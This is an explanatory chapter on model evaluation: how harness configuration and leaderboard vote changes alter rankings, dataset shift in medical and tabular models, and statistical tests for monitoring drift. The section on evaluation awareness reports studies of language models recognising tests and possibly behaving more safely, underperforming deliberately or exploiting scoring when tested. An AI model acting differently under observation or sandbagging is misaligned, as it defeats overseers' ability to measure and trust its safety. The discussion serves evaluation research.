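A ranking can also change when the questions and correct answers stay the same. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four well-known benchmarks, under 26 configurations. These differed in the order of the options, the labels and wording of the prompt, and how the software determined the model's answer. In 24 configurations, the software read the answer from the text the model wrote. In the other two, it took the option the model assigned the highest length-adjusted probability.

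Gemma4-31B scored between 31% and 89%, depending only on the configuration. Four models came first at least once. Two of them did so in only one configuration each, by one and three questions, and the other two shared the remaining 24. In otherwise matching prompts, Gemma4-31B won when the options were labelled with letters and Qwen3-14B won when they were labelled with digits, whatever the order of the options. On average, a configuration reversed about 29% of the pairs in the reference ranking. That is slightly more than the disagreement between whole benchmarks in the previous study, although the two studies used different models.

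Parupudi calls a question config-fragile for a model if the model answers it correctly under some configurations and incorrectly under others. Between neighbouring models in the ranking, such questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the score difference. The models were practically tied on the questions that both answered consistently. Parupudi concludes that the data do not establish the order of neighbouring models.

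The ranking of two models can be reliable even when fragile questions account for the whole gap between them. They accounted for the whole gap between Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3.2-3B and between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, yet Mixtral won under all 26 configurations and Qwen3-32B won under 25. By contrast, Gemma4-12B led Qwen3-14B by 0.1 points in the reference configuration but lost to it in 21 of the 26. A question counts as fragile if a model's result on it changes just once in 26 attempts, so almost any question that is neither very easy nor very hard for the model may qualify. The number of configurations that reverse a pair's order is more informative about the ranking's reliability than the share of the gap that comes from fragile questions.

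Some of the lowest scores may also reflect misread answers, because Parupudi's data do not separate wrong answers from ones the software could not interpret. The data include no proprietary models. Even so, a benchmark's configuration can change which model scores highest, so a score reported without it is incomplete.

### Three votes out of 57,477

Many people follow leaderboards based on votes instead of fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The leaderboard then estimates a strength θ for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which p is the probability that model A beats model B:

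log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B

This is the earlier formula for linking tests, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change to a leaderboard's votes that would put another model in first place. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking.

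| Votes from | Number of votes | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (a subset) | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |

Three votes can change the winner only if the lead is tiny. When 1,000 people choose between two equally good models, chance alone typically moves the count for either one by about 16 votes. The Chatbot Arena votes had therefore probably not established which of the leading models was better. The changes had to be much larger when Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the difference in the new order to exceed the margin of error. Swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena took one reversed vote without this requirement and 12 with it.

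The ranking as a whole was far more stable than first place. Thirty chosen reversals lowered its agreement with the original order only to about 0.985, and 30 random ones had almost no effect. Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed places, one by ten positions. Leaderboards routinely retire old models, so rankings can shift this way without any manipulation, though the researchers deliberately chose the most disruptive removal.

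### Changes that depend on the models

Miller and colleagues' theory helps explain why a targeted change affects a classifier so much more than an ordinary change of the same size. In their simplest setting, linear classifiers separate two classes, and the shift moves the data in some direction. If that direction is random and the data have many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the direction any particular classifier uses to separate the classes, so the shift barely affects that classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can instead move the data along the direction it uses, toward the wrong class.

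If data with 100,000 dimensions shifted in a random direction by half its spread, the accuracy of a classifier that started at 84% would have a 95% probability of changing by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. A shift of the same size in the worst direction for this classifier would lower its accuracy to 69%, but would not affect a classifier that uses a perpendicular direction. The guarantee that models stay on the line therefore holds only if the shift is independent of the models.

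Rankings have mostly survived ordinary revisions to test data. Removing 125 faulty medical questions left 12 models in the same order, except that it broke a tie between two of them. All seven models with published estimates on both METR's old and new task suites also kept their order, although the measured growth rate changed considerably. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions largely preserved rankings, even though it exposed weaknesses that the original scores had hidden. FrontierMath's second version adds little evidence either way, because only one model has a clear score on both versions of its hardest tier.

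When rewording the questions reverses the ranking of two models, the new ranking may be better. On one task in Jo and Wilson's study, Gemma 1B outscored Gemma 4B on the original questions, and a smaller Qwen model outscored the 7B version. When scores were averaged over many rewordings, the larger model led in both pairs, as one would expect.

A change to the test data can depend on the models being ranked even if nobody is trying to help or harm one of them. An auditor who corrects only the questions that one model failed gives that model an advantage. Discarding the questions that a model answers correctly, as TruthfulQA did with a version of GPT-3, puts that model at a disadvantage and probably also affects similar models. Replacing leaked questions mainly lowers the scores of models that had memorised them, and changing the ranking is the purpose of that revision.

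The effect of such a change also depends on the size of the lead. In Parupudi's study, Gemma4-31B won 16 configurations by a median of about 181 questions, so only a large revision could overturn a typical win. Llama3.3-70B won just one configuration, by one question, and a single correction to the answer key could erase that lead.

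## From benchmark data to the data a system meets in use

A benchmark score can be misleading even when the benchmark hasn't changed. The benchmark's data came from particular places, people and machines, and a hospital, bank or school that adopts a model will use it on data from different ones. Even if the better of two models on the benchmark still performs better on the new data, it may no longer be accurate enough to use.

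### Place, time, people and equipment

Location is the most visible difference, but it usually comes with several others. Two hospitals may treat different patients, order tests at different stages and use different machines. The hospitals in the tumour-image example discussed earlier stained and photographed tissue differently.

New kinds of cases can appear after developers collect their data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, give the example of a program that classifies lung sounds. If its training recordings predate COVID-19, the program has no basis for interpreting the sounds of that disease.

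The inputs also depend on who collects them. A specialist photographs a skin lesion close up and in good light, but someone using a phone app may frame it badly or photograph the wrong thing. Park and colleagues gave ordinary pictures of faces to a classifier that could only choose among seven kinds of skin lesion, and it labelled every picture as a vascular lesion.

Park and colleagues also tested medical models on other datasets for the same conditions. The skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, and a lung-sound classifier's fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from an electronic stethoscope. The equipment alone is unlikely to explain the lung-sound result. The classifier chooses among four answers, so unclear recordings should have moved its accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing. A score far below that suggests it gave the same wrong answer to almost everything, or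 that the two datasets use their labels differently. The skin comparison is also imperfect, because the new dataset labels tumours only as malignant or benign.

### The same detector, with fewer cases to find

Positive cases may be much rarer in use than in the test set, even if the individual inputs look the same. If one case in a hundred is positive in use, a test set with the same share has to be very large to contain enough positive cases, so test-set makers often include a higher share.

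The table shows how a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity performs on 10,000 cases under pure label shift, which leaves both rates unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

| | Half the cases positive | One in a hundred positive |
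|---|---|---|
| Positive cases flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Negative cases flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

When positives are rare, the detector raises 11 false alarms for each real case it finds. Its accuracy doesn't change at all, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would give no warning. In general, if π is the share of positive cases,

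precision = sensitivity · π / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))

The second term in the denominator explains the result. At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 negative cases for every positive one, so even a small error rate among the negatives produces many false alarms. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase precision only to 9.2%. Getting precision back to 90% would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

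Lower prevalence also makes the detector's negative answers more reliable. When half the cases are positive, 10% of the cases it clears are actually positive, but at a prevalence of 1% only about 0.1% are. The detector may still be useful for deciding which cases need no further checks, even though its positive answers are unreliable.

### TableShift and the share of each answer

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, studied how much accuracy models lose on groups they were not trained on. They used tables of survey answers, medical records and similar data for 15 practical prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will return to hospital or a borrower will repay a loan. For each task, they trained models on some groups, then tested them on new cases from those groups and on a group they had held back. The table shows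 the change in accuracy for a well-tuned standard model on seven of the tasks.

| Prediction | What differs in the held-back group | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A student's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| A borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| A person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| A diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
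| A person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| A person voted in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

The name of a shift is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's score. Gardner and colleagues found that moving to another region lowered scores by less than three points on all three tasks where they tried it, while moving to other schools lowered the score by more than 34 points.

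The drop in performance correlated most strongly with the change in the share of each label, at about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. One reason the label shares matter may be that models learn to favour the more common label. For example, if 80% of students' answers in the training data are correct, a model that always predicts "correct" will score 80% at similar schools but 50% at a school where only half the answers are correct.

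This finding is weaker evidence about pure label shift than it may appear. Gardner and colleagues measured only the change in p(y), without requiring that the distribution of inputs for each answer stay the same, and they note that nearly all real shifts mix several types. Methods designed for label shift did not close the gaps and often lowered accuracy on both the old and the new groups. With 15 tasks, a few large shifts also strongly affect any correlation. The average accuracy loss doesn't estimate what a typical model would lose, because the researchers kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap.

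They compared 19 methods. Some of those designed to cope with shift had smaller gaps, but mainly because they were less accurate on the original groups rather than more accurate on the new one. A model that falls from 80% to 75% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 76%, but the second is more accurate on both the original and the new data. Accuracy on the new data is therefore more useful than the size of the drop for deciding which model to deploy.

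### A sepsis model in several hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence about how models perform after deployment, because their records later show which patients became ill. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, describes an external validation of the first version, which tested it on patients from outside its development data. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

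Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) collected the scores it gave in live use during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. For each one, the researchers found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. AUROC in the table is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

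| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so its claim about how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without it held up reasonably well. But precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there. At Oregon's sepsis rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given MetroHealth a precision of about 50% instead of 20%.

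The thresholds matter just as much to a hospital adopting the model. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, whereas Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, even though both used versions of the same product.

Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

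All four systems had tuned the model, so these results don't show how it performs as delivered. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Staff could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6% and precision was 14.5%.

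Their results by age also show a limit of the prevalence formula. The table's fifth column gives the precision the formula predicts if the age groups differ only in how common sepsis is.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predicted precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 3% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 12% | 15.6% |
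| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 27% | 13.7% |

The observed order was the reverse of the predicted one. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but alerts were less often correct in the oldest group. Older patients probably have more abnormal readings for other reasons, which would raise their scores whether or not they have sepsis. A hospital with older patients would therefore see a different share of patients with sepsis, and also different readings among patients with and without it. Adjusting a published precision for local prevalence is better than copying it unchanged only if sensitivity and specificity are similar in the two populations.

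The figures also depend on what counts as one test item. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the analysis above uses one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues repeated the analysis hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. With the same patients and model, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, though they depend on the choice of an eight-hour window.

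### How tasks get into a language-model benchmark

A hospital can list the patients it treated, but there is rarely a list of all the tasks people might set a language model, so benchmark makers have to decide where to find items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and record how the items in each were chosen. Many benchmarks combined several methods. The last column of the table gives the widest claim each method supports without further evidence.

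| Sampling method | Used at least partly | Used alone | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted: choose items to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% | The kinds of task chosen, with weights set by the makers |
| Criterion: keep items that satisfy a rule | 46.2% | 10.8% | Items that satisfy the rule |
| Convenience: take a dataset that is easy to obtain | 39.3% | 12.3% | That dataset and others made the same way |
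| Random: draw items by chance from a defined range | 17.1% | 7.0% | The average over the whole range |

Convenience sampling was the only method used in 12.3% of benchmarks and was used in part in another 27.0%, for a total of 39.3%. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues give the total as 27.0%, so the true figure is uncertain, but it is more than a quarter either way.

One example is AIME, an American mathematics contest whose questions many evaluators reuse. Contestants may not use calculators, so question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can solve contest problems than that it can solve the same kind of problem with the awkward numbers found in an engineer's data.

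Random sampling avoids this kind of bias only within the set of problems that the test's makers sample from. A random sample of school mathematics problems supports a claim about school mathematics, but a tutoring company's customers may ask mostly about the hardest tenth of those problems, or send photographs of half-finished work. To decide whether a system suits its customers, the company could test it on a random sample of their requests. Even 400 requests would be enough to estimate the system's accuracy to within about five percentage points. Bean and colleagues make the related point that a small, well-sampled test can be more valid than a large one.

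Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% included tasks invented for the benchmark, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. For most of the others, readers have to judge for themselves how far the scores apply to real work. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference publication.

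### When a model can tell a test from real use

A language model may also respond differently when an input contains signs that it comes from a test, a problem that doesn't arise with a table of patient data. This matters most for safety evaluations, which are meant to show how a model will behave when nobody is testing it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. They gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical need or measured performance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest one tested scored highest.

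These results are direct evidence of dataset shift, since nobody could separate two samples from the same distribution better than chance. But some of the clues have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like real-use records seemed. All the judges found records from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. A different collection of records could therefore change the models' scores and even their ranking.

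Recognising a test when asked is also different from suspecting one during a task. In a study of whether models sabotage safety research, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish tests from real use when asked. Without being asked, the Opus model showed less awareness of being tested than the Sonnet model. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found suspicion of being tested in the models' written reasoning in 14% of episodes with a hazardous task and 10% of those with a harmless one, so hazards alone did not explain the suspicion.

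A model's internal activity can also contain information that its reasoning leaves out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models. A simple classifier applied to each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. The two sets of prompts also differed in subject and style, so the classifier may partly have detected those differences. Still, the fact that a model doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

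None of these measurements shows that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but a simple calculation shows how much it could distort results if it does. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 10% of the episodes it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 14% of the test episodes as tests, the measured unsafe rate will be 8.6%, which is a small error. If it classifies 80% as tests, the measured rate will be 2%. The second case is plausible, since Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's spoken awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

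Comparisons between models can't settle whether recognition has this effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found little correlation between most of them. The one strong correlation (−0.79) was that models better at identifying tests were less swayed by how a harmful request was framed. Model size did not explain this, but some other difference in training could have produced both abilities. The measure of test identification also mostly reflected sensitivity to the format of benchmark questions.

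Experiments that alter test awareness within one model are more informative. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's safety-relevant behaviour changed. These experiments show that recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does in an ordinary evaluation. The interventions can also disrupt a model in other ways. When Heidari and colleagues intervened strongly, some models produced empty or degenerate responses.

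Recognising a test could also raise or lower a model's score. The model may behave more carefully, or it may take more risks because it treats the consequences as simulated. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do badly or exploit the scoring method. An evaluator who knows only that a model often recognises tests therefore can't correct its score, because they don't know whether it is too high or too low.

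## Testing whether two sets of data differ

Before applying a published score to new data, an evaluator can check whether the new data resemble the data behind the score. A two-sample test does this without needing correct answers. It measures how much a source sample and a target sample differ and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Evaluators usually raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, so about one comparison in 20 will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the distributions are the same, because the samples may be too small to reveal a difference.

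Reliable tests have existed for decades for data with a single number per example, such as a patient's age. An image contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tests that compare them all at once can be much less sensitive. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore compares procedures that reduce each image to a few numbers, test those numbers, correct for the number of tests, and raise an alarm if the result is still significant.

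### Reducing, testing and correcting

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. For each sample, let F(z) be the share of examples whose value is at most z. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

Z = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

Suppose a classifier has reduced each image to ten class probabilities. Comparing two datasets then requires ten KS tests, one for each class. If the tests were independent and each used a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even when the tests are related, as they are here because the ten probabilities add up to one.

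With n examples on each side, the gap must then exceed roughly

√(−ln(0.005/2)/2) · √(2/n)

The gap needed to raise an alarm is about 0.08 with 1,000 examples in each set and about 0.24 with 100. If 62% of the source images have a "cat" probability of at most 0.01, but only 52% of the target images do, the gap of 0.10 raises an alarm with 1,000 images in each set but not with 100.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly. It uses a similarity score for pairs of examples, which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they get further apart:

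MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

One test adds the average similarity between examples within each sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between examples from different samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, examples are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. To find the p-value, the evaluator pools the examples, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and calculates how often these groups differ at least as much as the real samples.

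In a classifier-based test, the evaluator trains a new classifier on half of each sample to tell source examples from target examples, then measures its accuracy on the rest. With 100 images per side, the classifier learns from 100 images and must label at least 61 of the other 100 correctly to rule out guessing. With 1,000 per side, about 53% is enough. Recht and colleagues used a similar check on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, and the classifier's accuracy was barely better than guessing.

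### Why a classifier's own outputs worked best

Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added noise, rotated, moved and enlarged images, removed images of one class, altered images to fool a classifier, and combined some of these changes. They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The table shows how often some of the procedures detected a shift.

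| Reduction | Test | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| None (raw pixels) | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components | KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained neural network, 32 outputs | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Source-or-target classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

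Principal components are the combinations of pixels that vary most across the images. The chi-squared test compares how often the classifier predicts each class in the two samples. The binomial test compares a classifier's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing.

The class probabilities from a network trained to recognise the ten classes were the best reduction overall. Theory already supported using such outputs to detect label shift. If each mix of true classes leads a classifier to make a different mix of predictions, any change in the true mix will change the predictions, so comparing the predictions is enough to reveal the shift. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked well when the images themselves changed, which this argument doesn't cover.

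One likely explanation is that a trained network responds strongly to the features that distinguish the classes and less to other variation. Its probabilities also reflect changes in confidence. Noise might lower the probability of "frog" from 0.99 to 0.80 without changing the predicted class, which would explain why testing the predicted class alone worked so much less well. Having fewer numbers to test explains little of the advantage, because testing 32 numbers instead of ten raises the required gap at 1,000 images per side only from 0.077 to 0.085.

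These detection rates depend heavily on which shifts were simulated. With 100 target images, the class-probability method detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. An average detection rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a hospital using the method would detect 70% of the changes it encounters.

### Why a significant difference may not matter

The KS threshold largely explains how often the tests detected missing images from one class. Each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so removing all of one class moves a cumulative curve by about 0.10, removing half of it moves the curve by about 0.05, and removing a tenth of it by about 0.01. With 100 images in each set, the test should miss all three changes. With 1,000, it should detect only the complete removal, and with 10,000, where the threshold is about 0.024, it should also detect the removal of half. The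 detection rates should therefore be about 0%, 33% and 67%, and the observed rates were 7%, 40% and 70%.

Tests on small samples can also miss serious problems. If a faulty camera makes 10% of a system's images unreadable, accuracy could fall by nearly ten percentage points, but the cumulative distribution of any feature can shift by at most 0.10. A test comparing these distributions with 100 images from each set would usually miss the fault.

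Large samples have the opposite problem. With a million examples in each dataset, a gap of 0.0024 is enough for the test to report a difference, and almost any two real datasets differ by that much in some respect. The test even found a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues divided COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects, by camera angle. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

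Pure concept shift changes which answers are correct but leaves the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged, so no sample size is large enough to detect it from those alone. Detecting it requires the correct answers or some other evidence about them.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling the target examples that a source-or-target classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original model often gets them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample. However, these examples are chosen because they are unusual, so if only a small part of the data has changed, the model's accuracy on them may be far lower than on the target data as a whole.

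Other methods need no new labels and instead measure how easily classifiers can be trained to disagree on the new data. Detectron (2023) trains extra classifiers to agree with the original model on familiar data but disagree with it on the new sample. Disagreement should be hard to produce if the new data resemble the old. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron for samples of fewer than 100.

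*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to TabPFN and TabICL, two models that make predictions from tables of data. Its method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to give correct answers on a small labelled set of familiar cases and to change its answers on 128 new ones. If the new cases are like the familiar ones, these goals conflict, so the model does worse on the labelled set. If they are different, the model can change its answers on them with less effect on its labelled-set performance. CALD flags the new cases as different when the loss on the labelled set is unusually low compared with 50 runs on familiar data.

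Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table gives averages calculated from their results for individual datasets.

| Method | Alarms on the seven harmful shifts | No alarm on the seven harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| KS tests on class probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| Model's confidence in its answers | 95% | 45% |
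| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

MMD detected nearly all the harmful shifts mainly because it raised an alarm at almost everything. It raised one every time on a census task where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. CALD with TabICL was somewhat better than monitoring the model's confidence, but with TabPFN it was no better than the older tests on class probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, which a real user could not do. However, they report similar average results with a fixed rate.

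They also explain why no monitor of this kind can separate the two types of shift perfectly. Accuracy falls only if the new data contain more of the cases the model gets wrong. A bank may gain many customers of a type its model handles well, which is a large but harmless shift. A small increase in customers the model handles badly would do more damage. Without labels, the monitor can't reliably identify which customers the model gets wrong.

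Another approach is to decide in advance how much difference is acceptable and raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds that amount. *USAD* (2026) suggests this approach for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Its two test statistics detected every batch of altered images and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, which the study treats as a benign shift. But Recht and colleagues found that models lose 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and Nguyen and colleagues count it among their harmful shifts. A shift that is harmless when looking for attacks can therefore still mislead someone relying on a published accuracy score.

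### Monitoring as the data arrive

Operators of a deployed system will want to repeat the test as new data arrives. If they test fresh data every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% even if nothing changes. A Bonferroni correction over all the planned tests would control this risk, but it makes each test less sensitive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead monitor the error rate directly, using correct answers that may arrive late. They calculate an upper bound U on the model's original error rate and a lower bound L_t on its error rate after t new cases. The monitor raises an alarm when

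L_t > U + tolerance

If the original error rate is at most 12% and the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 17%. The bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so operators can check it after every case without increasing the overall false-alarm rate. The method makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it can also detect harmful concept shift.

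In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the image. Only the last change consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the tolerated ten points, although people would probably find it the least disruptive. How different the data look to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much the error rate will rise.

A monitor with access to labels can sometimes identify the type of shift as well as detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and others that adapts to mild covariate shift and classifies harmful changes as either concept shift or extreme covariate shift.

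Without labels, a second model can predict which cases the main model is likely to get wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor that raises an alarm when the share of such cases rises. They trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and tested them on other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The detection rate may look worse than it is, because any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model does not wrongly flag more cases after the shift, which operators can't check without labels. The second model would also be likely to miss concept shift, because it learned which cases were difficult before the correct answers changed.

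A compromise is to collect a few correct answers and have another model label the rest. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues use the true labels to correct for the labelling model's mistakes. They monitored a small language model with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions per step, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using only the true labels, so the extra labels removed only a small part of the delay. Delays are usually shorter for more harmful changes, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

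### Text and language-model inputs

Text has no fixed set of measurements, so a test first needs a way to represent it. Industry tools often track simple figures. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), they mostly use KS tests for continuous quantities and the Population Stability Index, which measures how much the shares of different categories have changed. These tools can easily detect that prompts have become longer, but they can't detect that users have started asking about a new subject unless someone has chosen to measure that.

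A classifier-based test can detect differences that nobody specified in advance. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small language model to distinguish two collections of text, then measures how accurately the model tells them apart on passages it has not seen. The model can use differences in grammar, content and style, and its small size makes it less likely to memorise the training passages.

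Samples of text can also differ greatly in size, for example when an evaluator compares a long document with a short answer. ASK-NN, a test by Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. With 300 reference points and 100 new ones from the same distribution, about 75% of the reference points should. A much higher share suggests that the new points come from a different distribution. Zakharov and colleagues apply the test to language models' internal activity and report that it is competitive with kernel-based tests such as MMD.

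When a language model chooses from a fixed list of answers, its choices may be enough to detect label shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a chi-squared test to compare the model's last 50 choices with its usual answer frequencies. The test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of answers that methods based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text had missed. These changes were large, with some news topics 10 or 100 times as common as others. But the same kind of test was among the weakest in *Failing Loudly*, probably because most of the shifts there altered the images instead of the mix of classes. An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect may therefore need more than one test.

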